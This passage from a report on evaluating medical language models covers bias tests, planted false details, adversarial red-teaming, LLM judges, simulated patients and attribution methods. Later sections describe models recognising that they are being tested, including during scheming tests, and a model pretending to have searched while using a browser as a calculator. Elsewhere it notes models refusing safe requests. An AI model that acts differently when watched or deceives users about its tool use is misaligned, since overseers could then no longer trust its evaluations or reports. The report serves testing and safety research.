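The same edits changed about five times as many predictions of death in the templates as in the full notes. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues raise the possibility that the models gave vital signs too little weight when a note contained a lot of other information. But a heart rate of 120 should count for less when the reader also knows the patient's diagnosis, medication and history. The test specifies only the direction of the change, so it can't show how large the change should be. The difference between templates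 and full notes is still a reason to distrust flip rates from short, artificial cases as estimates for long records.

A model can have a low flip rate and still be poor at predicting death. On the templates, GPT-OSS-120B had both the highest accuracy (93%) and the lowest flip rate (1.6%). But only 7% of the patients died, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would also be 93% accurate, and the model's other scores closely match those of such a program. Its risk estimates moved in the expected direction after 82.4% of edits, but rarely far enough to change the prediction. On the full notes, Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had a flip rate of 0.9%, and its risk estimates moved in the expected direction more often than any other model's. Yet it was right about only 28% of patients. Since so few patients died, it must have predicted death for most of those who survived.

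The expected directions are questionable. The scale gives a systolic blood pressure of 150 the same severity as one of 60, although in intensive care 60 is usually far more alarming. If an edit raises the pressure from 85 to 145, the correct answer under the scale is a higher predicted risk, so a model that sensibly lowers its estimate loses a point. Some edits also create impossible patients. The researchers drew "very low" oxygen saturations evenly from 1% to 91%, so a note might describe someone talking comfortably with a saturation of 10%. Editing systolic pressure alone can push it below the diastolic pressure, which cannot happen in a living patient.

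Edits that left a vital sign in the same severity band serve as a rough control. Llama 3.3-70B reacted strongly even to these, so part of its 15% flip rate on the full notes probably reflects sensitivity to numbers in general. That model and most of the others in the study are openly available, so a hospital can keep running one for years, and the results still apply there after newer models are released.

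### Labels that should not matter

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger invariance test in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds but identical clinical details. They collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage, testing, treatment and mental-health assessment.

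The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients labelled high-income, and no further testing more often for those labelled low-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises the study, adds that the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment. It reports that the models recommended mental-health assessment for LGBTQIA+ subgroups at six to seven times the rate for other groups. The patterns appeared in all nine models.

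With 1.7 million outputs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its *p*-value. A sixfold difference is far too large to come from random variation between runs. But part of the effect may come from including any label at all. People who write medical cases usually include details because they are relevant, so a model trained on such cases may treat any unexpected detail about a patient's identity as a clue. A set of placebo labels would help separate this effect from bias against a particular group.

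These models are now old, but the researchers have since tested a successor. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, with the 32 labels and with no label, and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 in ChatGPT too. The GPT-5 result is a good reason to repeat the test on GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't show how those models would perform.

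### When a difference between groups is warranted

Clinical advice should sometimes differ between groups of patients. A doctor should consider an ectopic pregnancy when a 28-year-old woman has sudden pain low in the abdomen, but a model that gave the same advice for a 28-year-old man would be making a mistake. A test that always required the same answer for both patients would therefore penalise some correct answers.

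A label, such as the patient's age, justifies different advice only if it changes the probability of disease given everything else in the case, and changes it enough to affect the decision. Suppose patients should go to hospital when their risk of an emergency reaches 2%. If a certain kind of chest pain means a 0.5% risk at age 25 and a 6% risk at age 68 (invented figures), the two patients should get different advice. If further symptoms raise the risks to 10% and 60%, both should go to hospital, and a model that sends only the older one makes a dangerous error even though it correctly links age to higher risk.

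Bayes' rule shows how far a real difference in disease rates between groups can justify different diagnoses. The odds of a disease after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if not. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black Americans than in white Americans. If the odds before any evidence were, for illustration, 3 to 1,000 for a Black patient and 1 to 1,000 for a white patient, a chest X-ray result with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the probabilities to about 23% and 9%. A doctor could then reasonably investigate sarcoidosis sooner in the Black patient. Without the X-ray, the probabilities would stay at about 0.3% and 0.1%, too low to justify the diagnosis in either patient.

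Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked models about medical images that he had not attached, so the right reply was to ask for the image. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* reports that the models instead invented a diagnosis from the patient's age, gender and race 18% of the time. On chest X-ray questions, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis for roughly 77% of young Black patients. The association between sarcoidosis and this group is real, but no plausible difference in prevalence could justify that rate.

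Models may also exaggerate the associations between diseases and demographic groups. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* describes a study that compared the patients models made up for various diseases with real populations. All the models overrepresented Black patients in conditions such as sarcoidosis and lupus. The median misrepresentation was 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for the older GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning linked a disease to a group without giving figures. The researchers note that the models may have been producing textbook examples rather than representative samples, which would be less worrying.

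A different answer is easier to defend for some labels in the *Nature Medicine* study than for others. Homelessness can justify more urgent care, because someone with nowhere to rest or keep a wound clean may deteriorate after discharge. A different answer based on income is harder to defend. Income might limit what a patient can afford, but the doctor and patient should discuss that, and they cannot if the model leaves out the scan without saying so.

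Mental-health screening is the most contentious recommendation. A model that recommends it for every member of a group, whatever brought them to the emergency department, is ignoring the case. One could argue that if depression is more common in the group, asking a few questions takes little effort and may help, but anyone who argues this must also support screening everyone else at similar risk. A tester could check whether the model does so by adding a different risk factor of about the same strength, such as a recent job loss, and comparing how often it recommends screening in each version. If it does so much more often for the LGBTQIA+ label, the level of risk can't explain the difference.

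Whether a difference is warranted also depends on how the hospital will use the prediction. When Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues edited gender and ethnicity, flip rates reached 23%, and most of the models that reacted predicted longer stays for Black patients. The researchers note that this matches known disparities in healthcare. If Black patients do stay longer because they receive worse care, the prediction could be accurate and useful for planning beds. But it would be a bad guide to treatment, because it would carry the effects of past neglect into decisions about future patients.

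A tester has to decide what to expect before seeing the results. For each case and label, physicians can record whether the advice should stay the same, become more urgent or become less urgent. They should cite a guideline or outcome study for any difference they allow, because otherwise their own habits could become the standard. Where they can't agree, the tester can report changes in the model's advice separately without calling them errors. If the model's answers don't change, testers need other methods to find out whether it represents a patient's race internally.

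### Planted false details

A tester can also add a false detail to a case. In 2025, Omar's group wrote 300 cases that each contained one fabricated medical detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a sign called "cardiac spiral sign". Six models accepted the fabricated details as real, repeating or elaborating on them in 50% to 82% of cases.

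The noise floor is not a concern here, since no model would mention serum neurostatin unless the tester had mentioned it first. The harm is harder to judge, because a simple count of acceptances treats all replies that accept the fictitious result alike. A reply that changes the treatment because of the result is more dangerous than one that lists it but still recommends the right treatment.

When Omar and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. One added instruction cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. A hospital would need to know which prompt a product uses to apply either GPT-5 figure. It should also check the instruction for side effects. The model might dismiss a rare but genuine test because the name is unfamiliar, and the tester could check for this by replacing each invented term with an obscure real one.

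*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classifies this test as unlike real conditions because it involves intentional misrepresentation. That is fair, since hospital staff don't invent laboratory tests to deceive a model. However, they sometimes mishear names, copy old mistakes and paste notes into the wrong record, and a model that elaborates on whatever it reads will make those errors look more credible.

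The group's next study used more natural material. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers inserted a single false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes and also used false claims from social media. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that models could repeat false claims from both sources. Mount Sinai says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, but HealthExec says it covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts.

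### A stress audit with six kinds of change

Real patients ramble, contradict themselves and mention the important symptom last. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested how seven models coped with this. They call their method AI-MASLD, after a liver disease, because they compare it to the stress tests that doctors use when resting measurements look normal. Clinicians wrote 240 cases, 40 for each of six kinds of change, and the models saw each case in a clean version and an altered one. The alterations were:

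- adding 30% to 50% of irrelevant detail
- replacing medical terms with everyday language
- making the patient's account contradict the clinical findings
- adding strong emotion
- telling events out of order
- changing the patient's demographics

The researchers defined three indices. The metabolic index measures how well a model extracts the clinical facts:

MI = recall × purity / log₁₀(tokens + 1)

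Recall is the share of the true facts that the model reports, and purity is the share of its reported facts that are true. Tokens are the words and word-pieces in its reply. The perturbation flip rate is the share of initially correct judgements that become wrong after the change. The counterfactual fairness index is 1 minus the difference in recall between two demographic versions of a case, averaged over 40 pairs.

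The models performed similarly on the clean cases, and five of the seven identified the most urgent problem in 39 of 40. With everyday language, each of the four largest models lost only 2 of its 39 correct answers. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's metabolic index by 39% and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by about 40%. The table shows two results on extraction and two on contradictions for five of the models.

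| Model | MI, irrelevant detail | MI, emotion | Flip rate, contradictions | Correct after contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 27.3% (9 of 33) | 29 of 40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.76 | 5.46 | 5.9% (2 of 34) | 38 of 40 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 1.06 | 0.41 | 5.3% (2 of 38) | 37 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.05 | 27.3% (9 of 33) | 26 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical training | 0.64 | 0.27 | 50.0% (14 of 28) | 20 of 40 |

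Shen and colleagues base their main warning on the compressed version of Qwen3-32B, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to run on cheaper hardware. It had the lowest flip rate of the five models on contradictions, but its ability to extract facts collapsed when a case contained irrelevant detail or strong emotion. The researchers call this pseudonormalisation, by analogy with advanced cirrhosis, in which liver enzymes can return to normal because few cells remain to release them. They think the model's answers were stable only because it no longer registered the changes.

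Shen and colleagues' own counts contradict that explanation. The compressed model judged 37 of the 40 contradictory cases correctly, eight more than GPT-5, so it was almost certainly responding to their content. The collapse occurred in different cases and on a different task, listing findings. The data therefore support a narrower warning, that a low flip rate on one task gives no assurance about another. GPT-OSS-120B, with its near-constant predictions of survival, is a better example of a model that is stable because it barely responds to the input. The study also cannot show that compression caused the collapse, because it compared the model with Qwen3-Max, a different and larger model, and not with an uncompressed Qwen3-32B.

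The indices also have problems. By the published formula, a perfect reply of 99 tokens would have a metabolic index of 0.5, but the reported values go above 6. The researchers must have used another formula or scale, so readers can't check the figures, although the ranking may still be sound. The reported fairness scores don't follow their definition either, and instead equal the share of pairs in which recall differed by no more than 0.2. The published example of a demographic change also changes the symptoms. A 45-year-old male engineer with a crushing sensation in his chest becomes a 68-year-old female cleaner who mainly complains of itchy feet and adds that her chest "felt a bit tight", so a model that treated the two patients differently could have been responding to the symptoms.

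The flip rates on contradictions also need to be compared with how often a model's judgement changes when the same case is rerun, but the study reports no reruns. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 abandoned nine correct judgements because its training had made it too agreeable. But GPT-5 also corrected five judgements it got wrong on the clean version. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur about 42% of the time. For the medically trained Qwen3-8B, the split was fourteen to six, which would occur about 12% of the time. That model was right in only half of the contradictory cases, which is reason enough not to use it, but repeated runs of the clean cases would be needed to show how many of its errors the contradictions caused.

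## Adversarial tests, conversations and the reliability of graders

In the tests described so far, researchers decided in advance how to change each case. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, a person or program keeps changing a case until the model fails or the attempts run out. A successful search proves that a failure exists and gives some idea of how hard it is to find, but it doesn't show how often patients would encounter it.

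A tester who has included more emergencies than occur in use can still estimate the model's failure rate in use by weighting the results, as described earlier. Weighting doesn't work for an adversarial search, because the attacker chooses each new version of a case in response to the model's last answer, and nobody knows how often a patient would write anything like it.

Repeated attempts also inflate the failure rate. If a model fails on 43% of altered versions, an attacker with five independent attempts at each case will succeed at least once in 94% of cases (1 − 0.57⁵).

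### Up to five rounds of changes

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, reported a failure rate of exactly 94%. They began with MedQA questions, on which 16 models had a median score of 86%. The median fell to 80% when the instructions said that more than one option could be correct, and the researchers kept that wording for the rest of the test. For each model they took 100 questions that it had answered correctly. A second language model, the attacker, then altered the questions over up to five rounds, with access to the earlier answers. It could use six kinds of change:

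- replacing the correct option with "None of the options are correct"
- reversing the question, so that it asks which treatment is not the best
- adding more plausible wrong options
- inserting irrelevant but authentic-sounding sentences
- adding a cue that invites a common error of judgement, such as an appeal to authority
- changing a vital sign or laboratory value to an impossible one

For the median model, 94% of the correct answers became wrong. Even o4-mini, the most robust model, failed on 69%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

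Pan and colleagues suggest that high MedQA scores may reflect superficial memorisation. The models did struggle when the questions changed, but some of the changes have little to do with medical practice. Reversing the question had the highest failure rate of any single change, averaging 60%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the study, classes this change as a low-plausibility test of reasoning and data-entry mistakes as highly plausible. A hospital would learn more from a separate failure rate for each level of plausibility. It would also need to know how many correct answers stay correct when the unchanged question is rerun five times, because a model that gets a question wrong 5% of the time by chance will do so at least once in five tries about 23% of the time.

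The researchers then tested the six models that did best on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, using those same cases. This time the attacker picked something the model had done right, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and tried to make it do the opposite. It succeeded in 76% of cases on average. These cases are closer to real use than exam questions, but the attacker still chose both the target and the change.

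Two of the study's other headline figures are easy to misread. The researchers report altering recommendations in 81% of fairness tests, but they did this by adding a sentence that invited an error of judgement. Changing the patient's identity altered only 24%, even though the attacker's task was to choose the label most likely to have an effect. The 74% hallucination rate comes from 131 prompts that the researchers kept because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given false or unfounded answers to all of them. The preprint also gives average rates of 62.6% for the nine proprietary models and 72.5% for the six open ones. Both are below 74%, so the overall average cannot be 74%.

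The privacy result is more worrying because it required no search. The researchers wrote 81 requests that would breach American or European privacy law if fulfilled. The models fulfilled them 86% of the time when asked directly, and 67% of the time when the prompt told them to follow those laws. The researchers designed the requests as traps, so neither figure shows how often models would breach privacy law in ordinary use, but busy hospital staff could easily make similar requests.

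### Refusals and worst scores

*CARES*, a 2025 benchmark, tests how models respond to harmful requests and to harmless ones that may look suspicious. It has more than 18,000 prompts covering eight principles of medical safety and four levels of harm. It classifies each reply as accepting the request, responding with caution or refusing.

The middle category matters because people with very different needs can ask the same question. Someone who asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous may be a parent whose child has just swallowed some, or may be thinking of suicide. A refusal could delay help for the child, and a bare number could endanger the person considering suicide. A cautious reply can direct either person to immediate help.

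Many of the models tested with CARES complied with subtly reworded harmful requests, but also refused safe requests that were unusually worded. Making a model refuse more often may therefore turn away more patients with legitimate questions.

Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, tested 11 models on 690 scenarios. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, some of which left out context, contained conflicting details or had other changes meant to provoke errors. Every model received the same set, so the scores are easier to compare than those from a search that adapts to each model. Each reply received a score from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the models.

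| Model | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Feier and colleagues, who all work for the healthcare AI vendor John Snow Labs, argue that the spread of scores and the lowest score are better guides to clinical reliability than the mean. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, averaged 0.973 despite failing at least one scenario completely. But by the lowest score, the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo is as good as GPT-5 and better than Claude Opus 4.1. The lowest score depends on a single reply out of 690, so one grading error can determine it, and adding scenarios can lower it but never raise it. The share of replies below a fixed score, such as 0.5, would also draw attention to bad failures and be much more stable.

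GPT-5 graded the replies first, including its own. People then reviewed 760 of them (about 10%), made up of all the high-risk scenarios, all disagreements and a random sample of routine ones. Most of their corrections were in safety-critical cases, such as chest pain, suicidal thoughts and drug interactions. GPT-5 tended to overrate replies that sounded empathetic but left out a necessary safety step. An LLM judge with this weakness will miss omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the study by Wu and colleagues.

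### MATRIX: hazards, a simulated patient and a judge

Testing whole conversations requires someone to play the patient and someone to grade the transcript. Lim, He and colleagues (2025) automated both roles in *MATRIX*, a method for testing systems that take a patient's history, for example in a routine call after cataract surgery.

They derived the test cases with methods from safety engineering. First they listed 17 types of patient input, such as reporting an emergency, making small talk or disagreeing with the system's summary. They then defined 28 behaviours that a safe system should show in response, and examined each with SHARD, a method in which engineers work through a list of keywords to identify ways a function could go wrong. For example, a system that should direct a patient to emergency care might omit the advice, give it too late or give it when nothing is wrong. This produced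 40 hazardous scenarios. The approach can identify a failure before anyone has observed it, but only if the developers, clinician and safety specialist who drew up the scenarios thought of the situation in which it arises.

The simulated patient, PatBot, is Llama 3.3-70B with instructions about the case and how to behave. The automated judge, BehvJudge, reads the finished conversation and decides whether the system behaved hazardously. To choose a model for the judge, Lim and colleagues made 240 artificial transcripts, 80 safe and 160 with hazardous behaviour that another language model had inserted. Ten clinicians labelled 24 transcripts each for comparison.

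| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are genuine. A grader that called every transcript hazardous would have an F1 of 0.80 here, because two-thirds of them were. Lim and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro for its near-perfect sensitivity. Given its specificity, it also flagged about 13 of the 80 safe transcripts. If only 5% of conversations were hazardous, it would raise about 150 false alarms and 50 genuine ones per 1,000 conversations.

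The researchers compared both the judge and the clinicians with the labels built into the transcripts, so these scores don't measure how often the judge and the clinicians agreed with each other. Only one clinician read each transcript, so it's unclear how often two clinicians would have agreed. It's also unclear whether they would have accepted the built-in labels.

Lim and colleagues then ran 2,100 conversations between PatBot and five models. The share of conversations in which a model behaved safely ranged from 20% for Llama-3-8B to 69% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models did worst in emergencies. On average, they responded safely 18% of the time when the emergency was related to the condition the call was about, and 33% of the time when it was unrelated.

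### How to validate an LLM judge

Testers can avoid LLM judges by searching replies for keywords or making a model choose from fixed options, but both methods introduce their own errors. Pan and colleagues argue that an imperfect model can still be a good judge because judging a reply against a known answer or a rubric is easier than answering. However, Feier and colleagues gave their judge explicit instructions, and it still overrated unsafe replies. Testers therefore have to measure how often a judge is wrong on the kind of replies it will grade.

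The measurement requires a set of real replies from the models under test, because artificial errors, such as those in the MATRIX transcripts, may be easier to spot than natural ones. At least two clinicians must have graded the replies independently, without seeing the judge's decisions. The set must include replies that the judge passed, because any errors it missed will be among them. If the clinicians often disagree, as the radiologists in the study by Wind and colleagues did, the tester should improve the definitions before blaming the judge.

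Simple agreement can be misleading when unsafe replies are rare. If 5% of replies are unsafe, a judge that passes everything agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes a reply. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.95, so κ is zero. Sensitivity and specificity are even more useful, because a missed danger and a false alarm have different consequences. The tester should report sensitivity for severe errors separately, which requires many examples of such errors. Even a judge that caught all 160 hazardous transcripts in a test like that of Lim and colleagues could miss up to about 1.9% of similar ones.

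The tester can also apply counterfactual edits to the replies. If a reply tells the 61-year-old with heartburn to call an ambulance, deleting that advice but keeping the sympathetic sentences should lower the grader's score sharply. Adding harmless padding should not raise it.

A model used as a judge may favour its own replies or those of related models. In the MATRIX study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and the model with the best result. A second judge from another developer would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

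Once the tester knows the judge's sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, it's possible to correct the failure rate. If the true rate is *t*, the judge will report

*o* = *t* · *Se* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *Sp*), which gives *t* = (*o* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Pan and colleagues used this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for their hallucination results because their detector was right in only 82% of 260 test cases. Applying it to the MATRIX results lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate from 31% to about 18%. The average failure rate for emergencies related to the call barely changes, from 82% to about 79%, so the judge's false alarms can't explain that result. The calculation assumes the judge makes errors as often on the new conversations as it did on the artificial transcripts. The tester should check this assumption on a sample, and repeat the validation whenever the judge's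 model or prompt changes.

### Simulated patients and real users

Lim and colleagues also checked whether PatBot seemed realistic. They showed 13 members of the public four pairs of conversations, each with one generated by AI and one between a real clinician and patient. In three pairs, most participants thought the AI conversation was more realistic. But a safety test needs a simulated patient that causes the same failures as real users do, and one that sounds convincing may not.

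Andrew Bean and colleagues compared simulated and real users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the randomised experiment introduced earlier. They asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Participants named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the user.

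| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real users with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, less often than when they received the whole scenario. Many users then left it out of their final answer. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with a message that gave only part of the necessary information. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

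The simulated users overestimated success and gave little indication of which scenarios real people would find difficult. When simulated users' accuracy in choosing the level of care was 10 percentage points higher in one scenario than in another, real users' accuracy was only about 2 to 3 points higher. Simulated users' accuracy in naming conditions was unrelated to real users' accuracy. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. The simulated users were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did.

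MedQA scores were no better at predicting how well users would do. Models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about conditions for which fewer than 20% of their users succeeded.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, and people with real symptoms may describe them differently from people who have read about them. Developers would need new experiments with human users to find out. Until then, a failure with a simulated patient is more informative than a success. A chatbot that gives bad advice after PatBot has clearly described an emergency is unlikely to do better with a less articulate patient. But good advice to PatBot doesn't show what would happen to a 61-year-old who mentions her heartburn but not her aching jaw.

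### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3-70B to distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. The probe they selected had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts used to test models for deception, and it classified 37% to 100% of the prompts as test-like, depending on the set. The difference can therefore be decoded from the model's activations, but this doesn't prove that it affects the model's answers.

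Newer models can identify tests almost perfectly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to recognise most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% in real use.

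None of these tests was medical, but many clinical vignettes look like questions from a licensing exam, and a model can probably recognise them. A tester could check whether this matters by presenting each case both as an exam question and as a message from the patient, then comparing the rates of under-triage. Several wordings of each version would serve as a control.

### Predicting failures from past conversations

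Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose a way to make tests much more like real use. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

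They evaluated the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's usual tests include challenging prompts, real user prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. Where the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, those prompts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall only 54% of the time, close to chance. The simulation, which samples conversations rather than searching for failures, was right 92% of the time on the same comparisons.

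The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming the same rates as for the previous model. The largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the way tools responded. Such differences would matter for a health chatbot that consults a patient's records.

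Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A hospital may have better material for its own purposes. It could take a random sample of messages patients have sent to its staff, have a candidate model write replies, and ask clinicians to check the replies for missed emergencies and other severe errors. Because the sample would have the same mix of cases as the hospital's real messages, the failure rate would need no reweighting.

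The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show whether a patient would understand the advice or follow it, and many of the participants in Bean's experiment went wrong at that stage. The simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. A developer would have to search for such a failure to find it before release. If each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every week had one conversation, the failure would occur about 30 times a week.

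## Attribution to the patient record: which findings moved the answer

To attribute a model's answer to its input, researchers divide the message or record into parts, such as symptoms and test results, and score each part by how much it affected the answer. A developer would have reason to worry if the jaw pain in the message from the 61-year-old with heartburn scored close to zero, even if the model had recommended an ambulance.

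### Removing a finding, reversing it, and gradients

The score depends on what the researcher compares the original record with. Suppose a record includes "no chest pain". Deleting those words removes the information about chest pain, while changing them to "chest pain" describes a different patient, for whom the right answer may well be different. A model's answer could change a lot after the reversal and not at all after the deletion, because the model treats a record that doesn't mention chest pain as if the patient had none. That would be sensible, so a deletion score of zero doesn't prove that chest pain has no effect on the model's answers. The researcher can also replace the words with "chest pain: not specified", which avoids the unnatural gaps that deletion may leave.

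With access to the weights, a researcher can instead compute a gradient, the rate at which the answer's probability would change if the numbers representing a word changed very slightly. *Usable XAI* (2024) points out that this takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas removal takes a separate run for each word. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the probability of an emergency is *p* = σ(*z*), and one finding raises *z* from 0 to 5. The probability is then 0.993, and the slope at that point, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.0066. At that slope, removing all 5 units would lower the probability by 0.03, but removing the finding actually lowers it by 0.49, to 0.5.

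### Sharing the credit between findings

Deleting one finding at a time, as in the earlier heartburn example, is called leave-one-out. It can give misleading results when the effect of one finding depends on another. Suppose a model's score for influenza is 0 with neither of two findings, 1 with fever alone, 0.2 with "no recent travel" alone and 2.5 with both. Deleting the fever lowers the score by 2.3, and deleting the travel history lowers it by 1.5. These effects add up to 3.8, although the two findings together raised the score by only 2.5. Leave-one-out can also understate importance. If either finding would be enough for the diagnosis, deleting just one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant.

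Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, address this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among the players. The researcher adds the findings in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score when it joins. For finding *i* among *n* findings,

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other findings, |*S*| is the number of findings in the set, and *v* is the model's score. In the example, fever adds 1 if it comes first and 2.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.65. The travel history adds 0.2 if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, which averages to 0.85. The two values add up to 2.5, the total change in the score when both findings are added.

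The calculation needs a score for every combination of findings. Eight findings have 256 combinations and 30 have more than a billion, so researchers have to sample or simplify. Random word choice can also make the model give different results for the same combination, and Naudot and colleagues show that the values may then not add up to the total. Storing the first result for each combination restores the correct total, but that result may not be representative, so researchers still need repeated runs.

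Researchers can test attribution methods too. In *ProMed* (2025), researchers added irrelevant facts, such as the patient's zodiac sign, to 100 MedQA cases. Recall for the top-ranked fact was 96.0% with Shapley values and 80.2% when they scored each fact separately. However, this measures whether the scores match clinical relevance. If a model did rely on the zodiac sign, an accurate attribution method should give that fact a high score.

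A more direct test is to delete the words with the highest scores and see how much the answer changes. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which used a model with under a billion parameters, methods that varied several words at once did better on such tests than leave-one-out. On a triage task, keeping only the words scored highest by the best method raised the predicted probability by 0.124 on average, because neutral and distracting sentences had made the model less certain.

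### An audit of how models use evidence

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, examined combinations of findings directly. They divide each case into evidence units, which can be symptoms, signs, history, test results or statements that something is absent. The model sees some of the units and a lettered list of possible diagnoses, and has to answer with one letter. The researchers record *s*, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each letter, and compute the diagnostic margin of a diagnosis *d*:

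*v*(*T*) = *s*(*d*) − the highest *s* of any other diagnosis

*T* is the set of units included in the model's input. If influenza has a log-probability of −0.2 and its closest rival has −2.2, the margin is 2.0, so the model assigns influenza a probability about seven times that of its rival (*e*² ≈ 7.4).

The interaction of a set of units *S* is the part of the margin that appears only when all of them are present:

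*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) · *v*(*T*), summed over all subsets *T* of *S*

For two units, this means taking the margin with both, subtracting the margin with each one alone, and adding the margin with neither. If the earlier scores for influenza are margins, then

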